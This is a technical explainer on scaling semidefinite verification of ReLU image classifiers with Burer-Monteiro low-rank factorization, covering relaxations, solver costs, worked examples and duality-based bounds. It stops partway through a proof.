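# Burer-Monteiro factorization for scalable semidefinite verification of neural networks

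## What does semidefinite verification of a neural network compute, and why is it expensive?

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a stated region. The usual test case is an image classifier. Changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example, and a verifier tries to prove that none exists within a given distance of a given image.

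One way to obtain such a proof is to solve a semidefinite program (SDP), which minimizes a linear objective over symmetric matrices that have no negative eigenvalues and satisfy a list of linear constraints. SDPs often settle cases that faster methods leave unresolved, but the standard solvers become impractical beyond a few hundred neurons. Burer-Monteiro factorization, named after Samuel Burer and Renato Monteiro, reduces the computation by writing the large matrix as a thin matrix times its own transpose. The original convex problem determines what the factorization has to preserve and what computation it has to save, so this report describes that problem first.

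### The attack problem

Take a classifier built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Let x₀ be the input, for instance the 784 pixel values of a handwritten digit from the MNIST data set. Each hidden layer computes

xₖ₊₁ = max{0, Wₖxₖ + bₖ},

where the weight matrix Wₖ and the bias vector bₖ come from training and the maximum applies entry by entry. From the last hidden layer xₘ the network computes one score per class, Wₘxₘ + bₘ, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

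Now fix an image x̂ that the network classifies correctly, one wrong class, and a radius ρ. The attack problem is to find the input near x̂ at which the correct class leads the wrong one by the least:

minimize wᵀxₘ + w₀ over all x₀ with ‖x₀ − x̂‖ ≤ ρ, where x₁, …, xₘ follow from x₀ by the layer equations.

Here w is the correct class's row of Wₘ minus the wrong class's row, and w₀ is the corresponding difference in biases. The minimum is the robustness margin against that wrong class. If it is positive for every wrong class, the image is robust at radius ρ. With ten digits, checking this means solving nine problems per image. Papers differ in how they measure distance. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2023), which brought factorization to this problem at useful scale, mostly uses Euclidean distance,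 so the allowed inputs form a ball. Most other work limits the change to each pixel separately (the ℓ∞ norm), so they form a box.

The layer equations make the problem nonconvex, and finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, but an attacker doesn't need it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack, repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that lowers the lead, then projects it back into the allowed region. The true minimum can't be higher than the lead at the final input, so PGD gives an upper bound on the margin. A negative bound means the attacker has found an adversarial example, but a positive one doesn't prove that none exists. As Zhang (2020) points out in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, a stronger attack may succeed later.

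A proof of robustness needs a lower bound on the minimum. If a verifier proves that the minimum is at least 0.3, no allowed input can flip the answer, including untested inputs. Verifiers get such bounds by solving a relaxation, an easier problem whose minimum is never above the true one. If the relaxation is too loose, its minimum is negative even though the image is robust, and the image stays undecided.

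### Exact search, the triangle LP and the relaxation barrier

The attack problem can be solved exactly. Each ReLU is either off, with output zero, or on, with output equal to its input. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function and the attack problem is a linear program (LP), which is easy to solve. A mixed-integer solver represents the states with zero-one variables and searches over them by branch and bound. It splits the problem on one undecided ReLU, computes a lower bound for each half, and discards a half when the bound rules it out. With k undecided ReLUs, the search may produce 2ᵏ cases.

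*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman et al., 2019) reports results for two MNIST networks of the same size, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The first was trained to resist PGD attacks. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, it misclassified 15.86% of the test images under PGD attack. A mixed-integer solver with a limit of 3,600 seconds could only bound the true worst-case error between 16.25% and 34.37%. The second network was trained specifically to suit LP-based proofs, and the solver found its exact worst-case error, 14.45%. The difficulty of exact verification therefore depends on training as well as size.

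The cheaper route is to relax each ReLU on its own. Write z for the number that enters a ReLU (its preactivation) and y for the number that comes out, and suppose the verifier has already proved that l ≤ z ≤ u, with l negative and u positive. Such preactivation bounds come from pushing the limits on the input through the network layer by layer. The graph of the ReLU over this interval is a bent line, and the smallest convex region around it is a triangle:

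y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Replacing every undecided ReLU with this triangle turns the attack problem into the triangle LP. Many fast verifiers solve this LP only approximately, by passing linear bounds through the layers.

Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of verifiers, including methods that work on the dual problem, cannot give tighter bounds than the best relaxation that treats each activation separately. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. For ReLUs, the best such relaxation is the triangle LP with the tightest preactivation bounds that the same kind of LP can supply. The researchers computed this optimum by solving an LP for every hidden neuron on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 CPU-years in total. On the PGD-trained network above, the best LP proved only that the error was at most 61.59%, while a fast approximate method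 gave an upper bound of 71.34% and PGD had found an error of 15.86%.

The convex relaxation barrier applies only to relaxations that treat each activation separately and use only the interval containing its preactivation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it with a tighter relaxation of the single neuron. Branch and bound also overcomes it, by splitting the problem into cases. According to Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, modern verifiers still resort to branch and bound by default, and it is effective in many settings but exponential in the worst case. Semidefinite relaxations are also outside the theorem's scope, as Salman and colleagues note.

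### From ReLUs to a matrix

The semidefinite route starts with a small piece of algebra. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, observed that y = max{0, z} holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0.

The equation forces y to equal 0 or z, and the two inequalities make it the larger one. Linear and quadratic conditions now describe the whole network exactly, and all the difficulty comes from the products of variables in the quadratic conditions.

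Next, give every product a variable of its own. Stack the number 1, all the inputs and all the hidden neurons into one long vector v, and let X = vvᵀ. Each entry of X is then a product of two quantities in the network; write X(p, q) for the entry that stands for p times q. The first row and column hold the plain values, since X(1, y) is 1 times y. For a ReLU with input z, the conditions become

X(1, y) ≥ 0, X(1, y) ≥ X(1, z), X(y, y) = X(y, z).

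The preactivation z has no row in X because it is a weighted sum of the previous layer plus a bias. X(1, z) and X(y, z) are shorthand for the corresponding weighted sums of entries of X. The input limit ‖x₀ − x̂‖² ≤ ρ² is also linear in X, since expanding it gives squares and values of x₀, which are entries of X, and known constants. Every condition is now linear in X, and so is the objective.

A matrix that satisfies these linear conditions need not have the form vvᵀ. If X(1, 1) = 1, it has that form exactly when it has rank one and no negative eigenvalues. The eigenvalue condition is convex but the rank condition isn't, so the relaxation drops the rank condition. More matrices are then feasible, so the minimum cannot rise, and it remains a valid lower bound on the margin. This is the basic SDP relaxation, which places no bounds on the hidden neurons.

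Without the rank condition, each quantity in the network becomes a vector instead of a number. A matrix without negative eigenvalues is a table of inner products between vectors, so X(y, z) is the inner product of a vector for y with a vector for z. An additional unit vector represents the constant 1, and a neuron's value is the component of its vector along that unit vector. If all the vectors lie on one line, they behave like ordinary numbers and the relaxation is exact. Otherwise, they satisfy the ReLU conditions without matching any real run of the network. For a modified attack problem with a target output, Zhang used this picture to prove that the SDP is generally exact with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions, and to explain why it is usually loose with several.

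Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the gap between LP and SDP with a two-neuron network. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over −1 to 1, and the neurons are y₁ = max{0, x₁ + x₂} and y₂ = max{0, x₁ − x₂}. Suppose the correct class leads by 2.5 − y₁ − y₂. The sum y₁ + y₂ never exceeds 2, so the true worst-case margin is 0.5 and the network is robust. The triangle LP gives each neuron its own upper bound, (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 for the first and (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 for the second. These add up to x₁ + 2, which reaches 3, so the LP's lower bound on the margin is −0.5 and it cannot prove robustness. In the SDP the two neurons share the same input vectors, and since x₁² and x₂² are at most 1, the squared lengths of the vectors for x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ add up to at most 4. A short calculation then limits y₁ + y₂ to 1 + √2, about 2.414. The SDP's lower bound on the margin is therefore about 0.086, which is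 well below 0.5 but still positive, so it proves the network is robust.

For a single ReLU, the triangle relaxation is tighter than the SDP relaxation, so the SDP's advantage comes entirely from these links between neurons. That advantage can grow with network size. For one hidden layer of h neurons on d inputs, with weights drawn at random from −1 and +1, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the LP gives an overestimate on the order of hd, while the SDP's value is at most on the order of h√d + d√h.

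In their experiments on trained networks, the SDP also did better than the LP, but its advantage depended on how the network was trained. They took 1,000 MNIST test images and let each pixel change by up to 0.1. On a network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, trained to resist PGD attacks, PGD succeeded on 9% of the images. The SDP failed to prove robustness for 18% of them, and the LP failed for all of them. On a network trained to optimize an LP bound, the SDP failed for 20% and the LP for 22%. So the SDP's extra computation helps mainly on networks that weren't trained for LP verification.

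These SDPs also included lower and upper limits on every hidden neuron, written as a quadratic constraint that keeps X(y, y) small. The true network always satisfies these constraints, but a solution to the relaxed problem may not, so adding them tightens the bound. Raghunathan and colleagues report that without them the SDP was useless on their networks because it failed to rule out over 90% of the error. This is in tension with a more recent result on deep networks, described below.

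### Multipliers and weak duality

A solver that stops slightly early reports a value slightly above the SDP's true minimum, and that value is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the robustness margin. Verifiers therefore rely on weak duality. The SDP minimizes ⟨C, X⟩ subject to ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ = aᵢ for each equality, ⟨Bⱼ, X⟩ ≤ dⱼ for each inequality, and X having no negative eigenvalues, where ⟨C, X⟩ is the sum of the entrywise products of the two matrices. Each equality gets a multiplier λᵢ, which can be any real number, and each inequality gets a non-negative multiplier μⱼ. Together they define the slack matrix S = C − Σλᵢ Aᵢ + Σμⱼ Bⱼ. For every X that satisfies the constraints, rearranging gives ⟨C, X⟩ ≥ ⟨S, X⟩ + Σλᵢaᵢ − Σμⱼdⱼ. If S also has no negative eigenvalues, then ⟨S, X⟩ cannot be negative, so Σλᵢaᵢ − Σμⱼdⱼ is a lower bound on the SDP's minimum and therefore on the robustness margin.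 This bound holds however the multipliers were found, and anyone can check it by computing the smallest eigenvalue of S. Better multipliers give higher bounds, and when the best ones reach the SDP's minimum, this is called strong duality.

### What the interior-point method costs

The matrix X has one row for each input, one for each hidden neuron and one for the constant. For an MNIST classifier with a single hidden layer of 200 ReLUs, Chiu and Zhang report a 986 × 986 matrix. (784 pixels, 200 ReLUs and the constant make 985, but the difference is negligible.) This small network therefore needs a matrix with about a million entries, which Chiu and Zhang describe as already close to the limit of state-of-the-art solvers such as MOSEK, a commercial package. Raghunathan and colleagues, who also used MOSEK, needed about 25 minutes per image for the SDP on a four-core processor, compared with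 5 minutes for the LP.

These solvers are interior-point methods. They keep every eigenvalue of X strictly positive as they approach the optimum from inside the feasible region, and they solve a system of linear equations at every step. They are accurate and usually need only a few dozen steps, but each step takes a lot of computation.

Published figures for the running time of semidefinite verification differ. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) gives O(n⁶) time and O(n⁴) memory, where n is the number of neurons. Chiu and Zhang also cite O(n⁶) as the worst case, while Zhang and colleagues give O(n³) per iteration, where n is the dimension of the matrix. None of these papers derives its figure, but the textbook operation count for interior-point methods explains both running times.

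In each step, the solver multiplies and factorizes n × n matrices, which takes on the order of n³ operations. It also solves a linear system for the multipliers, with one equation per constraint. For p constraints, this takes about p³ operations and requires storing about p² numbers. A symmetric n × n matrix can have up to roughly n²/2 independent constraints. With that many, the linear system takes on the order of n⁶ operations and n⁴ memory, the figures that Dathathri and colleagues quote. The basic SDP relaxation has only three constraints per ReLU and a few more for the input, so p grows in proportion to n and solving the linear system also takes about n³ operations. Setting up the system can take up to n⁴ operations if the solver doesn't take advantage of the zeros in the constraint matrices.

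The sixth power is therefore an upper bound for SDPs in general, and the basic relaxation stays well below it. The bound becomes relevant for tighter relaxations that constrain every entry of X. Computation time grows quickly in either case. If the network keeps its 200 ReLUs but its input changes from an MNIST digit to a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values, the side of the matrix grows by a factor of 3.3. Each step then takes 37 times as long at n³, or about 1,350 times as long at n⁶. The factorized form and the faster convex solvers that compete with it are both attempts to avoid this growth.

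### Deep networks and the vanishing interior

Heavy computation may not be the only obstacle. Interior-point methods need the SDP to be strictly feasible, meaning that at least one feasible X has only strictly positive eigenvalues. If both the SDP and its dual are strictly feasible, then both have optimal solutions and their optimal values are equal. Without strict feasibility, a gap may remain between the two values, leaving the solver with no reliable test for when to stop, and rounding errors may lead to a wrong answer.

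Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, found that this interior tends to disappear as networks get deeper. They computed the largest value that the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible X can take. If that value is zero, there is no interior. They tested narrow networks, with 20 neurons per layer and between 2 and 16 layers, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels, using 50 instances per depth for each data set. The solver used 512-bit numbers to limit rounding errors. Up to eight layers, it finished on at least 94% of instances, but the average of the computed values on MNIST fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ at two layers to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ at eight. At ten layers, the solver finished on 18% of the MNIST instances and 26% of the Fashion-MNIST ones, with averages indistinguishable from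 zero. At sixteen layers, it finished on none.

Ueda and colleagues offer two explanations for this. The first is a neuron that stays off for every allowed input. If the program sets an upper limit of zero for even one such neuron, that neuron's diagonal entry in X must be zero, so X cannot have only positive eigenvalues. They removed the inactive neurons that a fast bounding method could identify, but they stress that no fast method identifies all of them. However, their argument doesn't cover the neurons the method misses, because the program's upper limit for those neurons stays above zero and no longer forces the diagonal entry to be zero.

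The second mechanism is a neuron with very small incoming weights. The smallest eigenvalue of any feasible X is provably at most (1 + T)‖w‖², where w collects one neuron's incoming weights and bias, and T is a constant computed from the sizes of the earlier layers. A single weak neuron can therefore leave the feasible set with almost no interior. But this bound doesn't obviously explain the role of depth, since T tends to grow from layer to layer, which loosens the bound. Rescaling the weights so that no neuron is weak, a remedy based on this result, also failed.

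Ueda and colleagues compared that remedy with four others on 35 networks trained on full-size MNIST images, again with 20 neurons per layer. This time the solver used ordinary precision, and an instance counted as solved when the primal and dual values agreed to within 10⁻⁶. Rescaling the whole matrix variable helped little, as did replacing the ReLU with a looser, leaky version. Loosening the equation X(y, y) = X(y, z) by a tolerance of 0.01 did help. So did deleting the lower and upper limits on the hidden neurons, which leaves exactly the basic SDP relaxation. The table gives the share of instances solved. LayerSDP is an earlier refinement that adds constraints from the triangle LP.

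| Layers | SDP with hidden limits | LayerSDP | ReLU equation loosened | Hidden limits deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

Across the seven depths, the SDP with hidden limits fails on 41% of the instances, and removing the limits fixes 88% of those failures. Both figures, which appear in the paper's abstract, depend on the mix of depths. A test set without the three deepest groups would have shown almost no failures.

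Ueda and colleagues conclude that the hidden limits are a habit inherited from LP-based verification, useless for the SDP and even harmful. Their evidence doesn't establish that the limits are useless. They measured how much the bound loosens only on instances that every method solved, effectively networks of eight layers or fewer, and they don't report how many images each version proves robust. Raghunathan and colleagues did count proofs, on a wider network, and found that removing the limits ruined the result. Both observations are probably correct, with the limits tightening the bound where the solver can cope with them and hindering the solver where it can't. It's also doubtful that removing the limits restores the interior. In a separate test, removing them raised the average smallest eigenvalue at eight layers from about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, but at twelve layers the value was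 again effectively zero.

It is less clear than Ueda and colleagues suggest whether the problem affects the networks that verification papers usually test. They tried four such networks, on one instance each and in ordinary precision. Three have two layers of 100 neurons and were trained by Salman and colleagues and later used by Chiu and Zhang. The values for these were 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ and −1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and the value for the fourth, a nine-layer network, was −1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Ueda and colleagues interpret all four as a loss of the interior, but the first two are larger than the average for the two-layer MNIST networks in their main experiment, which they count as healthy. The nine-layer result fits their interpretation better, though a negative value there can only be numerical error.

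Proofs remain sound because weak duality holds with or without an interior, so multipliers that pass the eigenvalue check still prove their bound. For a deep network, though, there may be no multipliers that prove a bound equal to the SDP's minimum, whichever solver is used. Ueda and colleagues expect this problem to affect methods that use only gradients even more than interior-point methods, but they didn't test any gradient-only methods.

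## How does the factorization replace the large matrix?

The interior-point method stores the whole matrix X and factorizes matrices of that size at every step. Burer and Monteiro (2003), in *A nonlinear programming algorithm for solving semidefinite programs via low-rank factorization*, proposed optimizing over a factor of X instead. They write

X = UUᵀ,

where U has as many rows as X but only r columns. The number r is the factor rank, and the method pays off when r is small. Whatever numbers U contains, X has no negative eigenvalues, because qᵀXq equals the squared length ‖Uᵀq‖² for every vector q. The eigenvalue condition, usually the hardest part of an SDP, therefore drops out of the problem. Homer and Peinado had already tried a square factor on one graph problem, and Burer and Monteiro's step was to make it thin.

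The factorized problem is no longer convex, because a condition that is linear in X becomes quadratic in U. If X is a single number, for example, the condition X = 1 becomes u² = 1, which has two solutions, −1 and 1, and no point between them is feasible. An algorithm that moves downhill may now stop at a local minimum, a point lower than everything nearby but still above the global minimum.

Many factors U give the same X. If Q is an r × r rotation, then (UQ)(UQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ = X. This redundancy adds no bad local minima. Burer and Monteiro (2005), in *Local Minima and Convergence in Low-Rank Semidefinite Programming*, proved that U is a local minimum of the factored problem exactly when UUᵀ is a local minimum of the SDP restricted to matrices of rank r or less. Any bad local minima therefore come from the rank limit. With a square U there would be none, since the unrestricted SDP is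 convex, but the factorization would not reduce the number of variables.

### Why a few columns can be enough

Alexander Barvinok and Gábor Pataki independently proved that if an SDP with p constraints has an optimal solution, it has one whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ p. To see why, take an optimal X = UUᵀ of rank r and change it to U(I + tD)Uᵀ, where D is a symmetric r × r matrix and t is a small number. D has r(r + 1)/2 free entries, and each constraint imposes one linear equation on them. If there are more entries than equations, some nonzero D satisfies them all, and X can move in both directions along a line and stay feasible. The objective is linear along that line and X is already optimal, so the objective can't change. Moving far enough in one direction brings an eigenvalue to zero, which lowers the rank, and the same argument applies again until r(r + 1)/2 ≤ p. The argument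 also works for inequalities, because only those that hold with equality restrict D.

For one hidden layer of 200 ReLUs and a Euclidean limit on the input, the basic SDP relaxation has 602 constraints: three per ReLU, one for the input and one that sets X(1, 1) to 1. With this many constraints, some optimal solution has rank 34 or less, although X has nearly a thousand rows. The rank can be much lower. Zhang and colleagues point out that when the relaxation is exact, the SDP has a solution built directly from the solution of the original problem. Here, that solution has rank one. Chiu and Zhang never needed more than ten columns in their tests.

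An interior-point solver gets no benefit from this because, according to Zhang, it converges to an optimal solution of the highest rank, even if one of much lower rank exists. The theorem also shows only that a low-rank solution exists. A local search may need more columns than that solution's rank before it is guaranteed to succeed.

### The augmented Lagrangian

With the eigenvalue condition gone, the difficulty lies in the quadratic constraints. Burer and Monteiro handle them by adding penalties to the objective. Let eᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, UUᵀ⟩ − aᵢ be the amount by which U violates the i-th equality constraint. The augmented Lagrangian is

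⟨C, UUᵀ⟩ − Σλᵢeᵢ + (σ/2)Σeᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the constraint's multiplier and σ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm minimizes this function over U with λ and σ held fixed, then checks the total violation Σeᵢ². If the violation has fallen far enough, typically below a quarter of the best earlier value, the algorithm replaces each λᵢ by λᵢ − σeᵢ. Otherwise it leaves the multipliers alone and raises σ, typically tenfold. A penalty without multipliers would need a very large σ, and that makes the minimization numerically unstable.

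The inner minimization needs only the gradient 2SU, where S is the slack matrix C − Σ(λᵢ − σeᵢ)Aᵢ, so the algorithm never has to build X. It computes entries of UUᵀ only where C or some Aᵢ is nonzero.

Burer and Monteiro tested this algorithm on an SDP that bounds the size of the largest set of unconnected vertices in a graph. On 25 graphs it took about 42,000 seconds in total, while a rival gradient-based method took about 515,000 and hit its ten-hour limit on 13 of them. The speedup was much larger on an SDP for the maximum-cut problem, where the factorized method finished a graph with 20,000 vertices in 501 seconds and the rival took about 246,000. But the maximum-cut SDP is unusually well suited to factorization because its constraints only require every row of U to have length one. Burer and Monteiro could therefore rescale the rows instead of using the augmented Lagrangian. Rescaling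 is not enough for ReLU constraints, which tie the rows to one another.

Burer and Monteiro also acknowledged a weakness that is important for verification. When an SDP is used to bound a hard problem, they wrote, dual methods are much more valuable because of weak duality, while their own method would have to solve the SDP exactly. A factorized verifier therefore needs the multipliers as well as U.

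### A value and a spread for every neuron

Zhang wrote a rank-2 solver of this kind for ReLU networks in 2020, and Chiu and Zhang later gave the form for any rank, which they call (BM-r). The rows of U represent the constant, the inputs and the hidden neurons. Since rotating U doesn't change X, they rotate it so that the constant's row is (u₀, 0, …, 0), and in practice they fix u₀ = 1. The first entry of every other row is then the value of that input or neuron, and the remaining r − 1 entries are its deviation, which we call its spread. In a real run of the network, every spread is zero.

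Because the subscript 0 now belongs to the constant, the input becomes layer 1 and the first hidden layer becomes layer 2. The vector uₖ holds the values in layer k, and the matrix Vₖ holds the spreads, one row per neuron. With m as the number of the last hidden layer, the problem is to

minimize wᵀuₘ + w₀

over all the values and spreads, subject to five kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | What it does |
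|---|---|
| ‖u₁ − x̂‖² + ‖V₁‖² ≤ ρ² | keeps the input within radius ρ of the image |
| uₖ₊₁ ≥ 0 | makes every ReLU output non-negative |
| uₖ₊₁ ≥ Wₖuₖ + bₖ | makes every output at least as large as the preactivation |
| u(u − z) + ⟨v, v − s⟩ = 0 for each ReLU | replaces the equation y(y − z) = 0 |
| 1 + Σ(‖uₖ‖² + ‖Vₖ‖²) ≤ R² | keeps the whole factor within a radius R |

In the fourth row, u and v are the ReLU's value and spread, and z and s are those of its preactivation. The value z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a bias. The spread s is the same weighted sum of the previous layer's spreads, without a bias, since the constant has no spread.

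The input constraint uses ρ² to limit the change to the image and the input's spread together, so a smaller change allows more spread. The last constraint helps turn the multipliers into a bound. Chiu and Zhang choose R large enough that this constraint is slack at the optimum, so it doesn't change the minimum. For MNIST, they also require every pixel value to lie between 0 and 1. If the attacker may change each pixel separately, each pixel has its own input constraint of the same form.

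Fixing u₀ at 1 makes the second and third constraints linear, since they would otherwise contain products of variables such as u₀uₖ₊₁. Only the input limit, the ReLU equations and the bound R remain quadratic.

Chiu and Zhang solve the factorized problem with Knitro, a commercial solver for general nonconvex programs, rather than with the augmented Lagrangian. Like MOSEK, Knitro is an interior-point code, but it works on the entries of U. They take the initial values from the network's computation on an image produced by a PGD attack and set the spreads to small random numbers, which violate the constraints only slightly. Burer and Monteiro's gradient formula, 2SU, suggests why the spreads shouldn't be exactly zero. If a column of U is zero, the same column of the gradient is also zero, so a gradient method never leaves the lower rank.

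### From the attack problem to the SDP

The rank r determines which problem (BM-r) represents. When r = 1, the spreads have no entries, the ReLU equation becomes u(u − z) = 0, and (BM-r) is the original attack problem. For a network with n inputs and hidden neurons in total, X has n + 1 rows. Every positive semidefinite matrix of that size has a factor with n + 1 columns, so r = n + 1 gives the full SDP relaxation.

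Between these ends, the minimum can only stay the same or fall as r grows. Take any feasible factor and append a column of zeros. It is still feasible, its objective value is the same, and it now belongs to the problem of rank r + 1. Writing φᵣ for the global minimum at rank r, Chiu and Zhang obtain

true margin = φ₁ ≥ φ₂ ≥ … ≥ φₙ₊₁ = SDP minimum.

A low-rank problem is therefore at least as tight a relaxation as the SDP, but a verifier can't use any extra tightness in practice. Below r = n + 1 these problems are NP-hard in general, and a solver that stops at a local minimum returns a value above φᵣ, which can't serve as a lower bound. Chiu and Zhang use multipliers to prove their bounds, and these bounds can't exceed the SDP minimum at any rank.

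The factorization greatly reduces the number of variables in the verification problem. For the MNIST classifier with 200 ReLUs, the symmetric 986 × 986 matrix has 986 × 987/2 = 486,591 distinct entries, or roughly n²/2. A factor with ten columns has nr = 9,860 entries, a 49-fold reduction. The reduction grows with the network as long as r doesn't. With 3,072 inputs from a CIFAR-10 photograph and the same 200 ReLUs, the counts are about 5.4 million and 33,000, a 164-fold reduction. A triangle LP has roughly one variable per input and neuron, so at rank 10 the factorized problem has about ten times as many variables as the LP.

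The number of constraints doesn't depend on r. Checking them takes about as much computation as running the network r times, because the main work is multiplying each layer's values and spreads by its weights.

### The sphere behind each ReLU

Raghunathan and colleagues described the ReLU equation geometrically for the SDP. If **z** = (z, s) is the vector entering a ReLU and **y** = (u, v) is the vector coming out, the equation in the table becomes ⟨**y**, **y** − **z**⟩ = 0. The lines to **y** from the origin and from **z** therefore meet at a right angle, so by Thales's theorem **y** lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to **z**.

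At rank 1 the sphere is just the two ends of its diameter, 0 and z, which are the off and on states of the ReLU. With more columns, **y** can travel continuously from one state to the other. The two linear constraints cut away part of the sphere and leave a cap on which the output value is at least 0 and at least z. (Zhang writes the equation as an inequality, which fills in the sphere, but the cap has the same outline.)

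The looseness comes from the top of this cap. The centre of the sphere has the value z/2 and its radius is ‖**z**‖/2, so the largest possible output value is

(z + √(z² + ‖s‖²))/2.

If the spread s is zero, this equals the true output, max{0, z}. Any other s makes it larger, so an attacker in the relaxed problem can use spread to obtain an output that the real neuron would never produce.

### One neuron by hand

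The following calculation is not from a published paper. It finds the largest output of a single ReLU whose input has centre −0.6 and radius 1, and so ranges from −1.6 to 0.4. The true maximum is 0.4, and a relaxation can only overestimate it. The sloping edge of the triangle, y ≤ 0.2(x + 1.6), also reaches 0.4 at x = 0.4, so the triangle LP is exact.

At rank 2 the input is a vector (a, b) with (a + 0.6)² + b² ≤ 1. For a given a, the formula above makes the output grow with b, so b should be as large as the constraint allows. Then b² = 1 − (a + 0.6)², which gives a² + b² = 0.64 − 1.2a, and the largest output is

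(a + √(0.64 − 1.2a))/2.

Setting the derivative to zero makes the square root equal to 0.6, so a = 7/30 and the output is (7/30 + 0.6)/2 = 5/12, or about 0.417. The input vector is (7/30, √11/6), roughly (0.233, 0.553), and the output vector is (5/12, √11/12), roughly (0.417, 0.276). A real ReLU with input 0.233 would output 0.233. Adding columns doesn't change the result, because the formula depends only on the length of the input's spread. The SDP's maximum is therefore also 5/12.

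The excess of 1/60 can be enough to prevent the SDP from verifying an image. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.41 minus the output of this neuron. The true margin is 0.01, and the triangle LP proves it, but the SDP's bound is about −0.007, so the SDP leaves the image undecided.

In a deeper network, the excess can grow through later layers. The output vector has its own spread, which the next layer's weights may enlarge and its cap may turn into still more output. The basic SDP relaxation directly limits the spread only at the input.

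### How BM-Full adds preactivation bounds

Chiu and Zhang call the verifier described so far BM. Their second version, BM-Full, adds preactivation bounds. If a verifier has proved that a ReLU's preactivation lies between l and h, the output lies between α = max{l, 0} and β = max{h, 0}. BM-Full turns this interval into one quadratic constraint per hidden neuron,

(u − c)² + ‖v‖² ≤ d²,

where c = (α + β)/2 is the middle of the interval and d = (β − α)/2 is half its length. The output vector must now stay inside a ball whose diameter is the interval itself. Its spread can't exceed d, and it has to vanish when the value reaches either end. The constraint already implies that u is non-negative, so BM-Full drops the separate condition. If a neuron is off for every allowed input, the ball shrinks to the single point zero.

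This is the factored form of the limit that Raghunathan and colleagues placed on the diagonal entry X(y, y). They derived their intervals by simple interval arithmetic, while Chiu and Zhang solve the best available LP for each bound. Chiu and Zhang suggest that BM-Full could be used to tighten its own intervals, one neuron at a time, but they expect this to require an extremely large amount of computation.

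In the one-neuron example, the output lies between 0 and 0.4, so the new constraint is (u − 0.2)² + ‖v‖² ≤ 0.04. At the rank-2 solution, the left side is about 0.123, roughly three times the limit. The constraint keeps the output from exceeding 0.4, which closes the gap. This example overstates the benefit of BM-Full, because with a single neuron the preactivation bound is already the answer. In a real network, the bounds apply to hidden neurons, and their benefit depends on how much spread they keep from reaching later layers.

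BM-Full doesn't include the sloping edge of the triangle, so even with preactivation bounds, the factorized relaxation can be looser than the LP at a single ReLU. For example, suppose a neuron's input is bounded between −1 and 2 (again an original calculation). When the input is 0, the triangle allows an output of at most 2/3, but BM-Full allows an output of about 0.707, using the input vector (0, √2) and the output vector (√2/2, √2/2).

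## How can a nonconvex solve prove a bound?

The objective value that a local solver returns for (BM-r) can be above or below the true margin, so the value alone doesn't show whether the network is robust. If the solver stops at 0.2, for example, the network may be robust with a margin of 0.5, or a better attack may bring the margin down to −0.1.

Solvers such as Knitro return multipliers along with U, and weak duality gives a proven bound from those multipliers. Chiu and Zhang use a version of weak duality that also covers multipliers whose slack matrix S has a negative eigenvalue, so the bound is valid even if the solver stops early or reaches a bad local minimum. In those cases, the bound may be too low to be useful.

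### One dual problem for every rank

From here on, y and z stand for multipliers instead of the output and input of a ReLU. The input limit has the multiplier y₀, and the constraint X(1, 1) = 1 has the multiplier z₀. For the step from layer k to layer k + 1, the multiplier vectors are yₖ for the constraints that make the outputs non-negative, y′ₖ for those that keep the outputs at least as large as the preactivations, and zₖ for the ReLU equations.

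Multiplying every constant in the other constraints by X(1, 1) changes nothing, since X(1, 1) is 1, but it leaves each of them with zero on the right-hand side. The inequalities then read Gᵢ(X) ≤ 0 and the ReLU equations read Hⱼ(X) = 0. With C as the matrix of the objective, the slack matrix S satisfies

⟨S, X⟩ = ⟨C, X⟩ + Σyᵢ Gᵢ(X) + Σzⱼ Hⱼ(X) − z₀X(1, 1).

Weak duality requires multipliers that make ⟨S, X⟩ non-negative for every positive semidefinite X. Limiting the rank of X doesn't make this easier. If S has a negative eigenvalue with eigenvector q, the rank-one matrix X = qqᵀ gives ⟨S, X⟩ = qᵀSq < 0. If S has no negative eigenvalue, ⟨S, X⟩ is non-negative at every rank. All the nonconvex problems (BM-r) therefore share one convex dual, that of the SDP, so no multipliers can prove a bound above the SDP minimum, even where φᵣ is higher.

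### The bound, line by line

In Chiu and Zhang's Proposition 3.1, the multipliers of the inequalities are non-negative and λmin(S) is the smallest eigenvalue of S. The bound is

true margin ≥ φᵣ ≥ z₀ + R² · min{0, λmin(S)},

where R is the radius that limits the whole factor in (BM-r). To prove it, take an optimal X for rank r and write tr(X) for the sum of its diagonal entries, which is the squared length of the factor. Then

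1. φᵣ = ⟨C, X⟩
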